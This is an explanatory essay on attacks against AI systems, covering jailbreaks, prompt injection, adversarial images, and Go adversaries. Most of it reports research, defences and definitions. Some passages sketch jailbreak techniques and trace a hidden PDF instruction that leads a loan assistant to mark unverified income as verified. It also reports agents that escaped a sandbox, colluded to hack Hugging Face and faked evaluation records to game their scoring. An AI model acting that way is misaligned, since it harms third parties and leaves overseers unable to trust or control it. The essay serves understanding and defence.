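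The objection is largely right about causes. Suppose the bank's training data includes very few self-employed people. The scoring model will probably make more mistakes about them, which is a bias. It may also place the boundary between approval and rejection poorly for them, so that a small change in wording can flip the decision, which is a vulnerability. More data on self-employed applicants could well help with both.

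But even when bias and vulnerability to attack share a cause, fixing one can make the other worse. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), developers who correct for the underrepresentation of a group can make that group easier to attack. The correction can leave training examples closer on average to the model's decision boundary, so a smaller change is enough to push an input across it. Conversely, adversarial training can widen accuracy gaps between classes. Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to maximise accuracy, robustness and fairness together, in which case an organisation has to decide which to put first.

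Even when one remedy helps with both problems, the bank has to check the results differently. It can measure the gap again on a fresh sample of self-employed applicants to see whether the new data has reduced the bias. But to find out whether the vulnerability is gone, it needs someone to attack the retrained model, preferably someone who knows what has changed.

Musser and colleagues use the analogy to recommend that security researchers consult people who work on bias, but they would still handle AI vulnerabilities through existing cybersecurity processes. This seems sensible. A record of who labelled each training example, for instance, could help a developer find both careless annotators and saboteurs. The claim that attacks need different remedies from bias is therefore too strong. Some remedies work for both, but a developer who has used one to reduce bias still has to test it against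 an attacker.

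## How attacks differ from misuse

Misuse and attacks can hurt the same people in the same way. Suppose a bank's AI assistant sends customers a letter demanding an invented fee, and some of them pay it. If an employee asked for the letter, the assistant did what its user wanted, and the employee misused it. If an outsider uploaded a document with hidden instructions to send the letter, the outsider attacked the assistant by making it follow their instructions instead of acting for the bank and its staff.

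Whether an incident is misuse or an attack depends not only on who lost money but also on whether the system failed someone entitled to rely on it, such as its owner, its user or a person whose data it holds. If stickers on a stop sign lead a car to hit a pedestrian who has no connection with it, this is still an attack, because the car has failed its owner too. Querying a hospital's model until it reveals a patient's record is also an attack, because the model has failed the patient and the hospital, even though it gave the user what they asked for. In misuse, the system fails none of these people, and the user wrongs a third party with its help.

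The bank would respond differently to the two letters. It can treat the employee like any other dishonest employee, by checking the logs and taking away access. Those steps would do nothing about the hidden text, because the person who opened the document was honest. Requiring a second person to approve letters about fees would help in both cases.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak can be both an attack and misuse. For example, the bank's employee might get around the assistant's refusal to write a letter to customers, then use the letter to defraud them.

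Vassilev and colleagues classify jailbreaks as attacks solely because of the first step, getting around technical restrictions such as a system prompt or training that teaches the model to refuse. They call the attacker's goal misuse enablement. They don't distinguish between kinds of misuse, because the same techniques often work for many purposes and on many models. Some techniques put a request into a form the model can interpret but its safety training barely covered, such as a cipher or an uncommon language. Others exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for instance by giving it a character to play. An attacker could use either kind of technique to produce a fraudulent letter or malware.

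The name "misuse enablement" is slightly misleading, since a user can defeat a restriction without going on to harm anyone. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, could have had a good reason to do so in July 2026. After an intruder broke into its servers, its staff tried to analyse the intruder's commands with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on their own computers. Jailbreaking the commercial models would have been an attack on those models, even though its purpose would have been to investigate the break-in.

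Defeating a restriction and harming a third party are therefore separate matters, and they can occur together or apart:

| | The user harms a third party | The user harms nobody else |
|---|---|---|
| **The user defeats a restriction** | Attack and misuse: jailbreaking a chatbot to write fraudulent letters | Attack only: jailbreaking a chatbot to investigate a break-in |
| **The user meets no restriction** | Misuse only: asking an unrestricted model for fraudulent letters | Ordinary use |

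People also often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained about this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. By Willison's definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a language model, while prompt injection works only against applications that join untrusted input to a trusted prompt from the developer.

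For example, someone who sends a request straight to a hosted model with no system prompt may be able to jailbreak it, but there is no developer's prompt to override. The loan applicant's hidden text overrides the bank's instructions, but it isn't a jailbreak, because safety filters don't block loan recommendations.

The distinction matters in practice because the adversary is often a different person. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user, whereas indirect prompt injection comes from a third party and often harms the main user. A developer can respond to repeated jailbreaks by closing the user's account, but that would make little sense if the user's assistant had followed instructions on a malicious web page.

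Some attacks are both prompt injection and jailbreaks. Suppose the bank's public chatbot has a system prompt telling it not to give tax advice, and a customer gets it to give some anyway. By Willison's definition this is prompt injection, because the customer's text and the bank's prompt reach the model together, and the model's built-in filters don't block tax advice. By Vassilev and colleagues' definition it is also a jailbreak, because the customer has got around a restriction on the output. The definitions overlap because Willison classifies an attack by the part of the system it exploits, and Vassilev and colleagues classify a jailbreak by the attacker's goal.

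*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, where people deliberately use AI systems to cause harm; malfunctions, where systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society. The report has no separate category for attacks on AI systems. It describes them in a box under cyberattacks, within the discussion of misuse, and covers jailbreaks mainly in a later chapter, as ways around technical safeguards.

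This is a reasonable way to organise a report for governments, which mostly care about jailbreaks because of what people do afterwards. It suits prompt injection less well. An outsider who plants instructions in a web page isn't using the assistant in any ordinary sense, and the actual user may be the victim. Bengio and colleagues say that their categories can overlap. A policymaker who missed this might look for protection against prompt injection among measures aimed at malicious users.

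### Harmful requests that meet no restriction

Many people who want harmful output don't need a jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues describe "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people, mostly women and girls, into sexual images. If a pupil uploads a classmate's photograph to one of these apps, that is serious misuse but not an attack, because the app is working as intended.

The line between attack and misuse is less clear when the developer would have objected to the use. Suppose a scammer asks a respectable company's chatbot for a fraudulent letter and gets it on the first attempt, because the company never trained the model to refuse. The company surely has an implicit policy against fraud, so one could argue that the scammer has attacked the chatbot.

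This argument would turn nearly all misuse of respectable companies' models into attacks, so it seems better to distinguish rules for users from rules for the system. "Do not use this chatbot for fraud" is a rule for users, and the scammer breaks it just by asking. "This chatbot refuses to write fraudulent letters" is a rule for the system, and a user attacks the chatbot by finding a way to make it break that rule. Rules for the system can still be implicit. A company that trained its model to refuse in English may never have written down that the model should also refuse in Swahili, but someone who switches to Swahili to avoid the refusal is attacking the model.

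The boundary between attacks and misuse is somewhat blurred because refusals are unreliable. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, a person who asks once and happens to get an answer has found a vulnerability without doing much to exploit it. A person who sends the same request 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the model's responses are independent. That person is attacking the model, even though every message is identical to the first person's.

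A user may also avoid refusals altogether by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions and asking them in separate conversations, a technique on Bengio and colleagues' list of jailbreaks. In their example, the user asks how to reach a car's ignition switch in one conversation and how its wires connect in another. A car thief who splits up the task to avoid a refusal is attacking the model, because the developer's restriction covers the task as a whole. But a mechanic might ask the same two questions, and the developer may be unable to tell the mechanic from the thief.

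### Removing restrictions from one's own copy

Anyone who can adjust a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention and count it as an attack whether the user works through a fine-tuning service or retrains a downloaded copy.

Removing a model's refusals through a fine-tuning service should probably be classified differently from removing them from a downloaded copy. With a fine-tuning service, the model typically stays on the developer's computers, and the developer is still entitled to decide what it may do. If a developer publishes a model under a licence that allows modification, whoever downloads a copy is entitled to set the policy for that copy. A security company that removes the refusals to study malware hasn't violated anyone's security policy, and neither has a criminal who removes them to write malware, although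 using the malware would be misuse of the model and an attack on somebody else's computers. If the licence forbids the change, the developer may have a legal complaint, but it's not clear that a licence can set the security policy for a computer the developer doesn't run.

Vassilev and colleagues' broader classification does make sense for a developer still deciding whether to publish a model. The developer can't recall copies once the model is published, so its threat model has to include everyone who might retrain it. Bengio and colleagues point out that people who run capable open-weight models offline are outside any oversight. They also describe attempts to build models that resist harmful retraining, but say researchers have found this hard to do robustly.

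### An attack that nobody asked for

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in that AI agents had driven from start to finish. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. At first, Hugging Face knew that agents were responsible but not whose they were, and it wrongly suggested that the attacker had used either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

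In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't intend to release. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. The agents got out through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet, then uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets and run the agents' commands. They eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

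*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined why the agents did this. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had received exercises that were accidentally impossible. They soon worked out how to produce the "flag", the piece of data that counts as proof of success, but believed that the scoring software would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, although OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to beat.

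Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the incident as an extended form of reward hacking, in which a model obtains a reward by a method its trainers never intended. Nobody had asked for a break-in, so it wasn't misuse, and on OpenAI's side it looks like a malfunction. By contrast, in an intrusion that an AI developer reported in November 2025, people misused the developer's models to attack somebody else. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI did 80–90% of the work in that intrusion, but people made the critical decisions.

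For Hugging Face, the July incident was an attack whether or not a person was behind it. It closed the flaws, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines before it knew who was responsible, and it would have needed to do the same after a break-in by a criminal gang. The agents chose their target, shared what worked and tried other routes when one failed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat. Someone choosing a defence can treat this behaviour as deliberate. Hugging Face could secure its servers without answering the harder question of whether the agents had intentions in the fuller sense that matters for blame.

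It's less clear that this was an attack on an AI system, since the agents mostly exploited ordinary software flaws in the servers that process datasets. Their campaign against the test itself is a better example. They tried to get OpenAI's evaluation system to pass runs that should not have passed, and some developed a way to falsify a command's result in the record. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained such fakes, although all the fakes they saw were small trials. OpenAI was entitled to decide what should count as a pass, so the agents were attacking the system that was testing them. OpenAI therefore plans to change how it trains its models and to strengthen containment and monitoring, whereas Hugging Face could only improve its own security.

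### Attacks that protect people

Some attacks are justified, because some owners use their systems to do harm. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) collects examples of attack techniques that could help the people a system is used on. A photographer can alter pictures of a protest so that software is less likely to detect the faces in them. Someone who suspects a face-recognition company has trained a model on their photograph can use membership inference to check before deciding whether to sue.

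If a bank won't let outsiders examine its credit scoring model, a rejected applicant may have few ways to find out whether race or gender affects its decisions. One may be to attack the model by querying it to extract information. A defence that stopped competitors from copying the model could also stop the applicant from checking it for bias.

Artists can use Glaze and Nightshade, both from researchers at the University of Chicago, to change images in ways that people barely notice but that affect models trained on them. Glaze is meant to stop a model from learning to imitate an artist's style, while Nightshade is meant to teach a model false associations, so that a request for a dog might eventually produce a cat. Both use data poisoning methods to work against what the model's developer wants from its training data. They are attacks in the technical sense because the developer is entitled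 to set the policy for its own model, even if it had no right to take the pictures. Nightshade is somewhat harder to justify because it can also harm users of the model who never took anyone's pictures.

Albert and colleagues object to calling everyone who interferes with a system an attacker, because the word puts democracy protesters and academic auditors in the same group as criminals. They point out that a face-recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. They also worry about what engineers will do after labelling something an attack. In 2019 DARPA announced a programme to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived", without specifying who might try to deceive it.

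Albert and colleagues imagine a surveillance state whose police use face recognition against a peaceful protest. The protesters put on masks, so the police adopt software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters then try clothing and glasses designed to confuse the software, and the police respond by identifying people from their irises or the way they walk. Most steps in this scenario draw on published research. It shows how engineers who treat each evasion only as a flaw to fix could end up building more intrusive surveillance.

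Even so, security researchers often use "attack" without implying blame. Bengio and colleagues describe a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from the public. The attacks made the models violate their companies' policies on acceptable behaviour, but the project's organisers had invited them. A bug-bounty programme or an anti-hacking law may define the word more narrowly.

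"Attack" can therefore be a technical description, as long as "entitled" means legally entitled. People who disagree about the protest can then agree that the protesters are attacking the police's software, even if they disagree about whether anyone should help the police stop them. Albert and colleagues think vendors should refuse to strengthen systems against people defending their rights, but admit that such voluntary rules have done little to stop governments from abusing commercial spyware.

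## Altered inputs that cause wrong classifications

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A protester might attempt this by wearing clothing or glasses designed to disrupt face recognition. Those glasses are easy to see, but most research concerns digital images, which an attacker can often alter enough to change a model's output without a person noticing.

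### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose its input is a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It classifies the photograph as a cat if the total is positive and as a dog if it is negative. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, between two and three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

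If the attacker moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 at random, each change raises or lowers the score by 0.0001, and most of the changes cancel out. The typical total is √10,000 × 0.0001, or 0.01. But if the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one, every change lowers the score. It falls by 10,000 × 0.0001, or 1, a hundred times as much. A photograph that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, so the model labels it "dog". Random noise of the same size would almost never take the score below 0.55.

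With *n* pixels, weights of size *m* and a limit of *ε* per pixel, changes aligned with the signs of the weights move the score by *εmn*, while random changes move it by about *εm*√*n*. Aligned changes therefore move the score about √*n* times as far, and this advantage grows with the size of the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model got 1.6% of the original digits wrong, and 99% wrong after an aligned change of 0.25 per pixel. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper.

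### Following the gradient

A neural network doesn't have one fixed weight for each pixel. It does have a gradient, written ∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*, *w*), which gives for each pixel of the image *x* the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training already requires the gradient with respect to the parameters *w*, and the same software can compute this one. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method uses it as the attacker used the weights above:

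*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*, *w*))

The sign function reduces each component of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by *ε* in the direction that increases the loss. The attack takes a single gradient computation. With *ε* = 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, *ε* = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87%.

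A single-step attack works best when the gradient stays the same between the original image and the altered one, but it often changes. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that this attack caused error rates between about 63% and 69% on ImageNet for limits from 2 to 32 brightness levels, so allowing larger changes hardly helped the attacker.

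Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*, *w*))]

Here *α* is the step size. If a pixel has moved more than *ε* from its original value, the projection Π returns it to the nearest permitted value. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for testing robustness, uses a limit of 8/255, steps of 2/255 and 100 steps. Four steps are enough to reach the limit, so the other 96 mostly search for a more damaging combination of pixel changes within it. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can instead take steps that reduce the loss for that answer.

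### Attacks without the parameters

An attacker who can only send queries can't compute the gradient, but can estimate it. If the system returns a score, the attacker brightens one pixel slightly and measures how much the score changes. Doing this for every pixel of the cat photograph would take 10,001 queries per gradient, including one for the unaltered image. Changing many pixels at once in random directions, and keeping the changes that help, usually takes fewer queries. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start with an image that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the original image, rejecting any step that restores the correct label.

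The attacker may not need many queries, because adversarial examples often transfer, so an input altered to fool one model also fools another. An attack developed on a substitute model can therefore work against the real system. Goodfellow and colleagues tested transfer between an ordinary network and one they had trained to resist attack. Examples made for the resistant network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, and those made for the ordinary network fooled the resistant one 19.6% of the time.

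The second figure is slightly higher than the 17.9% from attacking the resistant network directly. An attacker with full knowledge can always use another attacker's examples, so they should never do worse than an attacker without that knowledge. The one-step attack must have missed some of the resistant network's weaknesses.

### Printed patches and signs

An attacker who prints a sticker controls the sticker but not the camera. The car may see it from the left in bright sun or from far away in the rain, and a pattern that depends on exact pixel values will probably stop working. The usual solution is to build the variation into the search. If *t* is a random change of angle, distance or lighting, and *δ* is the alteration to the sign, the attacker looks for the *δ* that maximises

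E[*L*(*t*(*x* + *δ*), *y*, *w*)]

In practice, the attacker simulates a few dozen views at every step, averages their gradients and moves *δ* in the average direction. They also have to restrict *δ* to colours a printer can reproduce.

Unlike in the attacks above, the attacker making an adversarial patch can change the pixels as much as they like, but only within a small area. They can design one patch to work on average across many background scenes and views, so that it also works in places they have never photographed. Patches and altered signs are usually visible, though a passer-by might take them for graffiti. An attack that fools a classifier won't necessarily fool a commercial vehicle, which may combine many video frames with other sensors.

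### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues think that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like a linear classifier. Engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, but this also lets small aligned changes add up. Their main evidence is that the fast gradient sign method works well even though it treats the network as linear. They also trained networks on digits with random noise added. These networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as a network trained without noise, as expected if a change's alignment matters much more than its size.

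*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each. If the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the explanation but not a looser one, because an attack only needs the gradient to keep the same sign for most pixels, even if its size changes.

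The main rival explanation puts the cause in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. Let the label *y* be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change *δ*:

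E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its relation to the label. It might be a faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats. People don't use the texture to recognize cats, but training rewards accuracy alone, so a model will rely on it as readily as on ears and tails.

In their key experiment, they imperceptibly altered a photograph of, for example, a dog until an ordinary model classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, choosing the new labels at random, so most of the pictures looked wrongly labelled to a person. They then trained a new model on these pictures, and it achieved good accuracy on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. The new model could hardly have learned what cats look like from pictures of dogs, so it must have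 learned from the alterations, which therefore contained patterns that real photographs of cats share.

In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by a model trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust model. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary model's features instead, the resulting model was accurate but had almost no robustness. Their explanation also accounts for transfer, because two models that learn from similar photographs will probably pick up many of the same non-robust features.

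Ilyas and colleagues accept that this isn't the only cause, since another researcher has built adversarial examples that don't use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of parameters. These bugs should be less likely to transfer to other models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection, arguing that non-robust features are less useful than natural ones because a model can't learn good general representations of images from them alone.

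In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) say that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted, and propose superposition as one. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers, as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out. The features have to overlap, so activating one also slightly activates others. Natural images activate few features at once, which keeps this interference small. But if ten unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, activating all ten has the same effect as a full "cat" signal, and an attacker can alter an image to do this.

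The last two explanations may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that a network trained to resist attacks drops features that interfere with others more than the ones it keeps do. In this account, the network needs less superposition because it has fewer features to represent after dropping the non-robust ones.

### Whether tiny changes are a realistic test

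Real attackers seldom have to keep their changes invisible. Someone uploading a pirated film can crop it, tint it or put a border round it, as long as people will still watch it. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could take the sign down. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) object to studying tiny pixel changes as a security problem without asking which attackers would be limited to them. They think security research on a set of attack rules should include at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply.

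The usual argument for testing with tiny changes is that they measure a model's worst-case behaviour, whether or not any criminal would use them. A change of 8/255 per pixel doesn't turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, so the correct label stays the same and any new error is the model's. A precise limit on the change also lets researchers compare defences and sometimes prove things about them. Most real attackers can make these changes as well as larger ones, so a model that fails the test will fail against them too.

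A model that withstands every change of 8/255 may still fail when someone rotates the picture or puts a sticker on it. It may even fail against changes that are small by a different measure. *Auto-ART* therefore tests models with limits on the largest change to any pixel, on the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of squares), and on the sum of all the changes. Gilmer and colleagues' objection seems right about security claims. A good score on the standard test is evidence about the model's worst-case behaviour within one limit, but a company would still need to show that its attackers must stay within that limit.

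### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. Minimising the adversarial risk *A*(*w*) means solving a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over *w* of E[max over *δ* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*, *w*)]

For each batch of training images, the developer first holds the parameters fixed and runs an attack to find a damaging *δ* for each image. The developer then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on them. The attack on the next batch uses the updated model. With a ten-step attack, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one, which makes training slow.

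Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network using the fast one-step attack, giving ordinary and altered digits equal weight in the loss. The error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because the attack only approximates the worst allowed change to each input, and a stronger attack might find changes that the training missed.

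RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for such models, tests each one with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. It reports robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary models. The table gives the most robust model on each test. All four use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a model after training, and RobustBench lists no models from after 2024.

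| Images | Limit on the change | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Even the best-defended model misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker alters them in ways people barely notice. Its true worst-case accuracy could be lower, since AutoAttack may miss some adversarial examples.

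Making a model robust also reduces its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The gap in the table is partly due to the ordinary models' better architectures. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap was between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some loss of accuracy is expected, because adversarial training stops a model from using features that help it classify ordinary photographs.

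### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that adversarial training can't. The developer builds a smoothed classifier *g* from any classifier *f*. To classify an image, *g* adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to each pixel value, runs *f* on the noisy image, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer.

Altering the image by *δ* shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by *δ*. If the shift is small compared with *σ*, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. Let *p*A be the probability that *f* gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, *p*B the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that *g* gives the same answer for every alteration with a Euclidean length below

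*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and *f* classifies 90% of noisy copies as "cat" and the other 10% as "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. In the worst case, a shift of length *d* reduces the probability of "cat" to Φ(1.28 − *d*/*σ*). When *d* is 0.64, this is Φ(0), or 50%, and the vote is tied. The paper also proves that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

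A radius of 0.64 is fairly small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so an attacker who spread the change evenly could alter each by only about 0.012, or three brightness steps. The usual limit of 8/255 allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, which exceeds the guaranteed radius. More noise would increase the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but it also makes the image harder for *f* to recognise, which tends to bring the probabilities closer together.

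The developer has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high confidence, and every classification requires many runs of the model. The certificate also covers only the stability of the answer, so *g* may be certifiably robust even when it misclassifies a cat as a dog.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go offers a test of whether adversarial examples will disappear as models improve, because the best Go programs play far better than people do, while image classifiers still make ordinary mistakes. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes Go as a favourable case for defenders, since an opponent can make only legal moves and playing well against attacks doesn't conflict with playing well in general. Beating a program within the rules doesn't violate anyone's security policy, so these games are evidence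 about worst-case behaviour rather than attacks in the full sense.

On their website *Adversarial policies in Go*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues describe an adversary they trained against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. It lets KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surrounds the ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo still predicts a win until long after it could have saved the ring. Amateurs can copy the trick, and it works against other superhuman Go programs.

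Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest, starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. But a retrained adversary still beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move. Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman at 64 steps. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, at 512 steps, using a different attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

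The second defence was to train an adversary and a defender alternately for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the final adversary beat it in 42% of games when the defender searched for 65,536 steps. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks harder, at least when the defender had plenty of time to search.

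For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local areas. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained adversary beat this program in 78% of games at 65,536 steps.

A hybrid of the two designs did better in Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games from the original attack, the attack's estimated chance of success fell from 70% against a convolutional network to 24% against the hybrid. But those games are a fixed set, and Tseng and colleagues also found fixed attacks easy to defend against. Training an adversary against the hybrid would be a harder test.

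In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says he thinks the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups of stones but fail for rings, which are rare in its training games. After training on many more examples, KataGo now judges the vast majority of the known positions correctly, but Wu still considers the problem unsolved. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might be a complete defence. Wu is more doubtful, because rings can combine with other features of the board in far too many ways to cover by adding examples.

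## Instructions hidden in what a language model reads

An attacker usually needs an automated search to fool an image classifier or a Go program, but can often fool a language model just by writing an instruction in plain English and putting it where the model will read it. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's, such as the hidden line in the loan applicant's PDF.

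### One sequence of tokens

Let *s* be the developer's system prompt, *u* the user's request and *d* a document from outside. The software joins the three into one text, and the model computes

P(next token | *s*, *u*, *d*)

Every earlier token can affect this probability. Putting markers between the parts and training the model to prioritize *s* over *d* make some outputs less likely, but nothing in the calculation prevents a token in *d* from determining what the model does next.

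The bank can't remove the document's influence, because it wants the recommendation to depend on it. If a payslip shows a salary of 40,000 instead of 20,000, the recommendation should change. The bank wants the model to use the facts in the document and ignore any commands, but the two can be hard to separate. A sentence claiming that the bank's underwriters have already approved the applicant is grammatically a statement of fact, but it may have the same effect as a command.

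Running the model on the bank's own computers wouldn't help either. The browser company Brave describes injections in Cotypist and Mozilla's Tabstack in *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*. It argues that the weakness is the same whether a model runs in the cloud and reads web pages or runs on a user's device and reads local files.

### Direct and indirect injection

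In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, someone else plants text in material that the model will read while working for the user. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* credits the term "indirect prompt injection" to Kai Greshake and a team at NVIDIA.

A customer who tries to inject instructions into the bank's public chatbot can see each answer and keep trying, but usually has only the access that the bank gives every customer. The loan applicant may never see the assistant's output, but the assistant works with the loan officer's access. An indirect injection may also work without any direct input from the user, as Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. For example, an assistant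 that sorts incoming email automatically will read whatever strangers send.

Planted material can also cause harm without an injection. In August 2026, Willison discussed an exploit in which an AI agent never followed malicious instructions from the website involved. After a reader pointed this out, he called it a "confused environment attack", because the exploit came from what the agent was exposed to.

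### From the PDF to an unauthorised action

Suppose the bank gives its loan assistant a tool that marks an applicant's income as verified, to be used only after the employer has confirmed the figure. The attack could then go as follows:

1. The loan officer asks for a recommendation. The software puts the bank's system prompt, a description of the tools and the officer's request into one text, and runs the model.
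2. The model outputs a request to open the applicant's PDF. The software extracts the words and appends them to the text. Extraction normally discards colour, so the white text now looks the same as the payslip around it.
3. The model continues the text. Without the hidden line, it might have a 1% chance of marking the income as verified straight away. The hidden line poses as a note from the bank saying that the employer has confirmed the figure, and raises that chance to 60%.
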